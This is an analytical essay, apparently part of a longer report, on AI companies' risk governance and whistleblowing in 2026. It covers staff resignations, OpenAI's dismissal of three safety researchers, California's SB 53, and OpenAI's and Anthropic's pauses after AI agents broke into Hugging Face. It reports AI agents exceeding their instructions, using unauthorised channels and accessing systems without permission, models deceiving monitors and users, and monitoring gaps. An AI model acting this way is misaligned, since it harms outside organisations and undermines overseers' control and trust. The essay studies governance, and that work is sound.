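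Outsiders can't check much of Robinson's judgement about the culture. But OpenAI could easily let them check his remark about colleagues by publishing how many of its safety staff have worked in hazardous industries. He may not have met those who have.

### What other people said when they left

Robinson called his resignation something of a cliché. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on the risks of very powerful models, resigned and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products". By June 2025, at least ten people had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025).

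Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He wrote in a public letter that "the world is in peril", and Scripps News reports that he also described how hard it was to make sure an organisation's principles guided its actions. That same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because it was exploring advertising in ChatGPT. She feared advertising would give the company a reason to influence users who had told it about their medical worries and relationship troubles.

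Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 got far more attention. PBS News reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon, who was 27 and had also worked at OpenAI, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives voice fears in private that they tone down for the press. He called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

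A columnist at The Daily Wire thought Coxon an unlikely whistleblower because he had been at Anthropic for five months at most. His roughly three years at OpenAI weaken this objection, but his short time at Anthropic did limit what he could have seen there. Coxon's alarm also came partly from public information. He said he was shocked by an outside group's published report on the Hugging Face attack by OpenAI's agents, and he resigned days after reading it.

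Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that two senior colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads research on supervising AI systems, said more senior employees were generally more concerned.

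Critics say that AI companies exaggerate the danger of their technology to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. Staff who own shares could also gain from this. The suspicion is reasonable for claims that the technology is immensely powerful, but it doesn't fit Leike, Sharma and Robinson well, because a company has little to gain from a reputation for building something powerful and handling it carelessly.

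Coxon, Hubinger and Marks mostly describe how dangerous they think AI is. An employee could share those fears and still believe that her company handles every warning well, and Hubinger comes close to this view. Leike, Sharma and Robinson tell us more about risk governance because they describe a gap between what a company says and how it works. Even they say little in public about particular warnings, such as who raised one, who received it and what happened next. Getting those details would probably take an inquiry like the one into the Challenger disaster.

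### What people say while they still work there

In June 2024 a small group of current and former OpenAI employees published a letter asking AI companies to be more open and to protect whistleblowers better. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024) reports that several current employees endorsed it anonymously because they feared retaliation.

Two years later, 1,386 people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. Jasmine Wang, who signed it while a safety researcher at OpenAI, guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at the leading AI companies, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Her guess implies a total of roughly 14,000 to 17,000 staff, though that number depends heavily on who counts as staff.

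The signatures are harder to interpret as evidence about culture. The 90% who did not sign may disagree, may not have thought about the request, or may have been afraid to sign. The request also concerns the speed of the whole industry, so a signatory might trust her own company to act on warnings and still want the government to slow its competitors, which would be consistent with the race model.

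Staff were more critical of their managers when they spoke anonymously. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* summarises a report that Axios published on 24 November 2026, based on more than two dozen sources. According to the report, some unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. The sources also described tests in which models were difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control. Some employees thought the companies could still fix these problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

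Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that several employees feared executives would put profit before safety and felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. This is hard to reconcile with Marks's remark that concern rises with seniority, and with Coxon's claim that executives are privately afraid. Marks may have meant senior researchers, and opinions may differ between the two companies. Executives could also be afraid but press ahead because they expect a rival to do so, in which case the staff below them would see only the decision to press ahead.

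OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

Four days later, Fortune published *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), based on interviews with three former employees and two other people familiar with the company. They said Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Seven people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, largely because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and they recruited most of their first employees from people already worried about AI. The company now has more than 5,000 staff, so even if the first 500 had all joined because of safety, they would make up less than a tenth of the workforce.

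Anthropic also sold shares to the public in November 2026 and ended the first day with a market value of about $1.76 trillion. A company spokesperson said it remained true to its vision and wanted AI companies to compete on safety. Five people's accounts can't establish what 5,000 colleagues believe, and those who have left may be describing a company that has since changed. But growth and a stock market listing would put pressure on any founding culture. People have now left Anthropic with complaints like those its founders once had about OpenAI, which suggests that well-intentioned founders aren't enough to preserve that culture.

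### Interviews by researchers

Academic researchers can ask everyone the same questions, including people who had no plans to complain, whereas reporters mostly hear from people who have something to say. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed about 25 technology workers responsible for bringing ethics into product development. The workers described policies, practices and outcomes that had little connection to one another, the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan predicted.

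Ali and colleagues found that companies put product launches first and did not welcome concerns that might delay one. The companies rewarded what they could measure, but ethics was hard to put into numbers. Holmstrom and Milgrom described a similar problem, in which pay tied to measurable tasks draws effort away from other tasks. Companies also reorganised their teams so often that workers kept losing the contacts they relied on to get anything done. As a result, whether a concern was heard depended on one person's willingness to press it, and that person took most of the career risk. The risk was greater for people from marginalised groups.

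A second study from the same year, *It's About Power* by Widder and colleagues, drew on 21 interviews and a survey of 115 people who work on software. Many could name an ethical concern but lacked the power to resolve it, and insecure jobs and company incentives held them back. The respondents came from many kinds of organisation, so the result is not specific to large technology companies.

Both groups of researchers relied on volunteers, as reporters do. They also worked before AI agents could break into other companies' computers, and the ethics workers dealt more with problems such as unfair treatment of users than with catastrophes. Managers may take a warning about a catastrophe more seriously, or find it less believable because nothing like it has happened yet. Still, the volunteers' accounts fit what Leike and Robinson said about launches, and the volunteers were not trying to justify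 a resignation.

### What it costs to speak up

Much of an AI researcher's pay comes as shares that vest, meaning they become hers in stages if she stays. Suppose the evaluator has $4 million in vested shares and $2 million that will vest over the next two years. If she resigns to speak publicly, she gives up the unvested $2 million. If her company can also cancel the vested shares of former employees who criticise it, she could lose all $6 million.

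Until 2024, departing OpenAI employees had to sign a promise not to criticise the company or risk losing vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who organised the June 2024 letter, refused to sign and told The New York Times that he was prepared to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them and released former staff from most such promises.

Large fortunes can also make people freer. Someone with several million dollars that nobody can take away can afford to lose her job, and another AI company will probably hire her. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the best researchers have extraordinary influence because they are so few. Some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and favourable vesting terms, and company policies let them post fairly freely on X. An investor in OpenAI told her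 that chief executives have to take safety seriously to keep these people.

This protection depends on being hard to replace. A famous researcher can call her employer reckless and keep her job, but a junior evaluator who has no savings and whose visa depends on her job is much less free to do so, even though she may be the first to see a warning sign.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 11 September 2026, Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. The Straits Times reported the post in *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. About three weeks after the post, OpenAI dismissed him, along with Jasmine Wang and another safety researcher, Mikita Balesni.

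The fullest account of OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers is a Wall Street Journal article, reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI was investigating a leak about the design of its models and suspected an outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, of passing on the information. Its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with him. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising concerns. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential.

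The three dispute OpenAI's account. They had been pressing the company not to adopt designs that would stop people from reading a model's reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a proposal on this with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the outside group that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He says the company told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email, though she had asked almost a year earlier to have her access removed. OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem.

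In a statement printed in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three researchers had described, but did not say what it was. In a report carried by KBC's *OpenAI fires workers for mishandling ‘sensitive information’*, the BBC said it understood that the dismissals were over information and not safety concerns, but did not explain how it knew. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

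The public evidence can't settle this. AI companies have real secrets to protect, such as details of a model's design that a competitor could use. But people who work with outside safety groups have many more chances to break a confidentiality rule than people who never talk to outsiders. So even a rule that OpenAI applied fairly would affect its safety researchers most, and a manager who wanted to remove a critic could usually find a breach. An independent reviewer could compare these cases with how OpenAI treated less outspoken staff who broke the same rules.

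Whoever is right, other employees have seen the company remove three outspoken colleagues who say they got no written explanation. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He is not neutral, but the reaction he describes is to be expected. Zvi adds that Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed earlier, says the company used a pretext to punish him for taking security concerns to the board.

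In a letter to OpenAI's safety committee, the three asked the company to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. Zvi points out that the company would have said so whatever it intended, and that staff will believe it only if it gives something up to show that critics are safe. Clear written rules would be a start. Anthropic has told staff they should share information with METR's embedded evaluators, with exceptions that include the design of its models.

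### What California law protects

California's SB 53 has legally protected some of these employees since January 2026. It covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

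Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to report. The company must give whoever made a report monthly updates on its investigation, and tell its directors and officers about the reports at least once a quarter. If the company punishes someone who then shows that their report contributed to the decision, it must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

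This law would cover the evaluator, and she could report her finding without going through the research lead. But she found it ten days before the launch, and the directors might not hear about it for three months. She would also have to judge whether a model that broke into a simulated network posed a "specific and substantial" danger. The research engineer who saw the same result might have no protection because risk is not part of his job.

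The law does not protect posts on X, interviews with reporters or conversations with an outside group such as METR, and most of the public testimony of 2026 took one of these forms. The law also doesn't help much with complaints like Robinson's, that a company is too optimistic. A separate California law protects employees who report illegal conduct, but that does not include being too optimistic.

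### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who leave a company in protest are not typical of its staff, and two dozen anonymous sources can show that a worry exists but not how common it is. If 1% of the employees at a company of 5,000 thought it was reckless, those 50 people could supply a year of resignations and anonymous quotations even if everyone else was content. The public record could look the same if half the staff thought so but kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs.

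Those who stay are also a selected group, because they have more shares still to vest and people who can't bear the culture have already left. The statements aren't independent of one another either. Safety researchers at different companies often know each other, read the same posts and move between the same few employers. Balesni's estimate that AI is more than 10% likely to kill all humans came two days after Hubinger's. He may have reached it himself, but the two estimates aren't independent evidence.

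A company could learn more from a survey run by outsiders, as long as it published the response rate. Asking staff whether safety is a priority would mostly measure attitudes. It would be more useful to ask whether they had seen a safety problem in the past year, whether they reported it and what happened afterwards.

Open criticism can also be a good sign, because it can mean that staff feel safe speaking up. Edmondson's better-led hospital units recorded more errors for this reason. Hubinger and Marks both lead teams at Anthropic, and they felt able to say publicly that their employer's product might cause human extinction. Most of the public criticism in 2026 came from staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the best governance grades from the Future of Life Institute. Staff at xAI say less, but that doesn't show that its culture is better.

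The dismissals allow a rough test that anyone could run by counting posts. If OpenAI's researchers posted much less criticism after 1 October 2026 while Anthropic's posted about as much as before, the freedom Korbak had praised was probably more fragile than he thought. However, a quiet month might also mean that staff had started raising their concerns internally.

Freedom to speak is only part of a working risk structure, because what staff say also has to be able to change decisions. Curi reports some cases where it seems to have done so. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a planned $25 million donation to a political group that researchers had criticised, and employees say they helped persuade the company to support state laws it might once have resisted. OpenAI says that what it sees in its own technology ultimately drives its policy positions. These were also decisions about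 politics, and cancelling a donation saves money, whereas delaying a major model can cost a company billions.

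## How AI companies decided when safety was costly

AI companies have made only a few public decisions in which safety conflicted with a large amount of money. OpenAI's board made one in 2023, Anthropic made another when it changed its rules in February 2026, and OpenAI made several more in the second half of 2026. Most of what outsiders know comes from the companies themselves, but the companies have published enough to show who noticed a danger, who could have acted on it and roughly what acting cost.

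### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. The board ran the charity that controlled the company, and it could dismiss him without the agreement of investors or staff. Executives had complained to directors about Altman, and four of the six directors concluded that he had not been consistently candid with them. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president.

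Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and their shares would have been worth little if the company had collapsed. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

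The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but they could not make hundreds of researchers keep working for them. A board that wants to stop a launch could face the same problem if the delay would cost its staff money and a competitor was eager to hire them.

We can learn less from the case about dangerous models, because the board never said it had found one. In March 2024, a law firm that had reviewed the events reported that trust had broken down and that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If the directors had been able to show the staff a specific danger, more of the staff might have supported them.

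### Anthropic's promise to pause

From 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training more capable models if it did not have the safeguards to match. Under a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause on its own if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

When Anthropic changed the rule, nobody had reported a particular model that was too dangerous to continue with, so the company had not yet had to follow the rule. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them, so the people the rule was meant to restrain could release themselves from it.

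Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful companies carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It also thought that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements, such as protecting a model from a hostile government's spies. The race model supports the first argument, since one careful team in that model does little to prevent a disaster.

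Critics replied that a promise to pause matters most when rivals are close, because a company will then be tempted to continue. The new version lapses in that situation. Chris Painter of METR also worried that without a fixed point at which work must stop, the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. NASA's engineers had a fixed standard for their O-rings and still persuaded themselves to accept breaches of it. A fixed standard therefore isn't enough, but it does require someone to sign a waiver to exceed it.

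Anthropic's argument is a good reason to want rules that cover every company, but a weaker reason to drop the promise, because a careful company that pauses might persuade governments or competitors that the danger is real. Pausing would have cost Anthropic a great deal of revenue, and nobody knows how likely it was to persuade them.

### The money at stake in 2026

By the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public while warning it about their technology. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that in June Anthropic filed confidential papers for its listing. Three days later it announced that it was on a path towards AI systems that could improve themselves, and its officials wrote that the world needed a way to slow or pause development. Less than a week after that, OpenAI's leaders published a similar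 post, and the company announced its own filing the same day.

The companies also watched each other closely. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025 amid a "code red" over fears that it was falling behind Google and Anthropic. In September 2026, OpenAI researchers attempted a famous mathematical problem after seeing rumours that Anthropic had solved it, and were excited when their model seemed to have succeeded.

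Employees own shares in these companies, so delaying a model can cost them money too, but they don't all respond to that incentive in the same way. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a slightly better chance of surviving. He was assuming that the gain in safety was certain, though, and people deciding whether to delay a model can never be sure of one.

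Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Nolan reports that the company's value has since fallen from about $1.76 trillion at the first day's close to nearer $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, an employee whose shares were worth $6 million at that close would have about $3.4 million. Nobody has shown that news about safety caused the fall, but directors and staff can now see within minutes how investors react to a delay. A listing can help a cautious board a little. Anthropic's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so its shareholders can't easily claim that a postponed launch surprised them.

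### Three warnings before the Hugging Face breach

On 11 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal test of their hacking skills. People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble three times in the previous seven weeks.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an unauthorised message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call traced it to agents using the message board, but decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. An internal service then failed on 4 July, and the security team opened an incident the next day, but the leaders in charge of the response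 did not know the message board existed. The team removed the weaknesses it had found and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed.

OpenAI was also slow to discover its part in the breach. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack, and the next day OpenAI got in touch as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to stolen passwords and keys. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the staff asked Hugging Face to cancel these and learned that it already had. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

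The staff on call in June apparently had the authority to stop the evaluation, since they considered stopping it and decided not to. They had no reason to think this alert was different from others. OpenAI's responders seem to have treated the agents' behaviour as a fault to repair, much as Columbia's managers had classed foam strikes as a maintenance issue. OpenAI says in its technical report that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can require people from several specialist teams. The team that saw the agents in May and the leaders who handled the failure in July each had part of the relevant information.

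OpenAI also had monitors that could have caught the behaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. The company had concentrated them on the training runs and internal coding agents it considered most dangerous. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too favourable, because the company improved its monitors after studying this incident.

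OpenAI's planned repairs are mostly about ownership and escalation. The company said it would define which behaviours staff must escalate, name the teams that must respond, and decide who can pause an activity and who can approve restarting it. These are basic questions for any risk function, but OpenAI had a framework, an advisory group and a board committee before it answered them clearly. Those bodies were set up largely to judge models and safeguards before a launch, and on 27 June the decision was up to whoever was on call.

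### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI let outsiders study the incident, which few companies do. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say they worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

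But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked the investigators to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. All three warnings came before 7 July, so the investigators were not asked to find out why the warnings had changed so little. The only public account of that is OpenAI's own. The Rogers Commission could question Thiokol's engineers and their managers separately and compare their answers, but nobody has published anything similar about OpenAI's on-call staff.

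A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted neutral investigators to have access like that of America's National Transportation Safety Board after a plane crash. METR has also asked for more thorough investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these would examine what safeguards were active, whether training had caused the behaviour and whether the company's remedies would work. METR accepts that they could take weeks or months. But its questions are mainly about the model. An investigator would also need to ask who read each alert and what else that person had to do that day.

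### Anthropic looks through its own records

When OpenAI announced a pause in August, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kinds of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had already disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three of these incidents to a mistake in setting up a test environment that another company ran. As at OpenAI, responsibility for the test was split, but here it was split between two companies. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman, the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic started checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face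 breach. The letter adds that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

Anthropic later wrote that its tests before release also "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added a test of what a model does when a task has no permitted solution.

Anthropic had another gap in coverage. In May 2025 it introduced filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. Both companies had built a safeguard, described it to the public and then failed to switch it on in one part of the business. Anyone who scored the companies' published frameworks would have missed this, but an internal auditor with a list of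 every place where a model runs should have found it.

Anthropic suspended some tests for several weeks and wrote new rules for outside testers. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. They made up about 3% of the workforce it had by November and would otherwise have worked on products it could sell. The move also suggests how the company had divided its staff between products and security before the incidents.

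### The August pauses and the release of Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI also said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI had identified the risk through its own evaluations, before anyone outside the company had used the model.

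OpenAI announced a wider slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

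OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but did not publish a total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is small for a company its size. The new monitoring may cost far more over time. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing power needed for whatever it monitors, so for every $100 million the company spends on running monitored models, it would spend another $20 million on monitoring.

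The pause also led to a new rule for stopping work. If the monitors raise one of the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced before the Challenger launch, because the people who want to continue have to prove that the alarm is false. If the rule had applied on 27 June and the alert had counted as serious enough, the staff on call would have needed a reason to let the evaluation run.

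The rule covers only training runs, tests and other internal uses of a model, and pausing one of those for an afternoon disrupts a company less than delaying a launch. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after saying that it could not rule out the Critical level. By then it had concluded that the model did reach that level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful use. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got access first so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems.

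None of this violated the framework, which allowed OpenAI to go ahead with a Critical model once it had suitable safeguards. But OpenAI decided which safeguards were suitable, and it was about to launch a model it said was better than Anthropic's best. Outsiders can't tell how many of the 27 days were a delay without knowing the original launch date.

### Shelving one model and releasing the next

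In the second half of September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission. It paused training of its most advanced models and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

OpenAI also delayed telling Australia's government about access to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Deciding to tell people outside the company is separate from deciding to stop the work, and a company can do one well and the other badly. In July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, but Hugging Face was already investigating and would probably have traced the attack anyway. A government that has noticed nothing depends on the company to tell it. OpenAI's August plan included settling who coordinates such notices, "where appropriate".

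On 28 September OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model due to reach customers as early as October. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns and that Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, the company withheld the model because it went beyond what users had asked for, sometimes without their permission, and misled users about its actions more than GPT-6 Astra did.

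This comes closer than anything else in the public record to the evaluator's story. Staff found a problem in a nearly finished model and told people who could act, and the launch did not happen. The cancellation was also embarrassing, because OpenAI's annual developer conference began the next day. But the company still had plenty to sell. GPT-6 Astra was 25 days old, and Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI had released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before and was promising more soon.

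OpenAI's competitors did not wait. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra fell behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on some coding tests and behind Google's cheaper Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely used overall index. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's listing. If OpenAI would otherwise have released GPT-6.1 Astra in October, customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for a better model.

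The new model scored 62 on the index, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 but behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced that the company had cut its main prices by 20%. OpenAI would have to sell 25% more to earn the same revenue, though the model needs less computing power for many tasks. A company under this much commercial pressure has a strong reason not to shelve two models in a row.

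InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It was also OpenAI's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI released it with this worrying rating seven weeks after withholding its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The two decisions may be consistent, because the ratings describe what a model can do, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it behaved. A more capable model can behave better.

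The day after the launch, OpenAI published an account of its training pauses and the delay to GPT-6.1 Astra. Inc. Russia reports that the company had also introduced Control Room, which lets staff see what its models are running internally and stop it quickly. Exame (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a general halt by 24 November, although some of their staff wanted one.

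### Did the rules bind, or did the incidents?

One reading of these events is that risk governance worked, because a framework that existed only for show would not have led OpenAI to pause development and give up a launch. Before the breach, OpenAI had promised to pause development if a model reached the Critical level, and it did pause when Astra came close. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and it says Astra played no part in that attack. It then gave up an October launch because its staff found that a model did not meet the company's standard.

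The other reading is that the incidents led to the decisions, which the companies then described in the framework's terms. The table lists each decision with what had happened shortly before it.

| Decision in 2026 | What had just happened | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February | No public incident | None, and it avoided a possible one |
| OpenAI lets the evaluation continue, 27 June | An internal alert | None at the time |
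| Anthropic searches its old test records, 23 July | OpenAI's admission two days earlier | Staff time |
| OpenAI pauses some training, announced 18 August | The breach, and Astra's test results | Two weeks of training |
| OpenAI pauses training again, September | Its disclosure about government websites | Not published |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | The training pause a week earlier | An October launch |

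Every costly restraint in the table came after the Hugging Face breach became public. Before that, one company loosened its rules and the other did not act on a warning. OpenAI wrote in August that the breach and Astra's results had together made its work on safeguards more urgent, which doesn't fully fit either reading. The phrase "cannot rule out" also leaves room for judgement. Staff who had just watched their agents attack another company were probably more willing to use it in August than they would have been in May.

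The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the hardest to explain under this second reading, because nobody outside OpenAI had reported any harm from the model. But Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company in August, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Another scandal might have cost OpenAI more than a few weeks of sales. A company that cared only about profit could have made the same decision, so the decision alone doesn't show that the safety standard outweighed commercial interests.

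Some people doubt that safety was much of a factor. Trump suggested that the executives who called for a slower pace had other motives, and sceptics say that both companies had financial reasons to delay their listings because computing power was costing them so much. Such motives may explain some of the public statements, but they do not explain well why OpenAI would stop training it had already planned and then take on the extra cost of monitoring.

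The two main readings are compatible. After Deepwater Horizon, BP gave a central safety division the powers that Hopkins would have recommended years earlier. An incident can frighten a company into building a structure that keeps working after the fear has gone. It can also produce a few months of caution that fade when competitors catch up, which is what Rasmussen expected of safety campaigns. Neither company has yet gone through a long quiet period with its new rules, so it is too early to tell which outcome applies.

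In February, Anthropic dropped its written promise to pause, but it still suspended tests in the summer and delayed a later model's training to improve security. This suggests that the promise mattered less than either side tends to assume. However, those measures were limited, and nobody knows whether the promise would have required more.

### The records that would settle it

The most useful record would be a dated list of internal warnings, showing how serious each was and what staff did about it. Suppose a company logged 20 serious warnings in each of three periods. The invented figures below show how many of the 20 would have led someone to stop work under each explanation.

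| Explanation | Before the breach | Just after it | A quiet year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules were already working | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| The breach caused temporary caution | 2 | 14 | 3 |
| The breach led to rules that last | 2 | 14 | 12 |

The public evidence covers only a small part of the first two columns. OpenAI has disclosed three warnings from before the breach, none of which led to a lasting stop, but it chose them because the breach followed. Its staff may have stopped other evaluations in the spring that the public hasn't heard about. People also tend to grade warnings as more severe after a scare, so outsiders would have to regrade them without seeing the dates.

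OpenAI could publish the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, the date staff wrote it down, and how GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did on the same tests. If OpenAI set the standard before testing began and GPT-6.2 Astra passed it comfortably, the structure deserves much of the credit. If GPT-6 Astra would also have failed, OpenAI raised its standard during September, and the incidents are the likelier cause. If GPT-6.2 Astra did little better than the withheld model, competition may have mattered more than the structure or the incidents.

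It would also help to know what executives expected a delay to cost at the time of each decision, and whether anyone argued for going ahead. A risk function that can get a launch postponed only when forecasts show little loss of sales is much weaker than one that can do so regardless, but the two could have identical records.

The embedded evaluators and auditors the companies have promised could see some of these documents, if their terms allow it. Alabama's attorney general might get others through the subpoena. But investigators looking into a breach have little reason to ask about warnings that led somebody to stop a test in time. Without records of those warnings, it would be hard to tell how often the rules had worked.

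## How far the lessons of other industries carry over to AI companies

AI companies have followed their new rules for only a few months, while some older industries have sustained safety reforms for decades. David Robinson's call to run AI laboratories more like nuclear plants assumes that AI companies could sustain reforms that long too. Whether they could depends on what made the older reforms last. The best evidence comes from American nuclear plants, the US Navy's submarines, airlines and hospitals, although results from hospitals are mixed.

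### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

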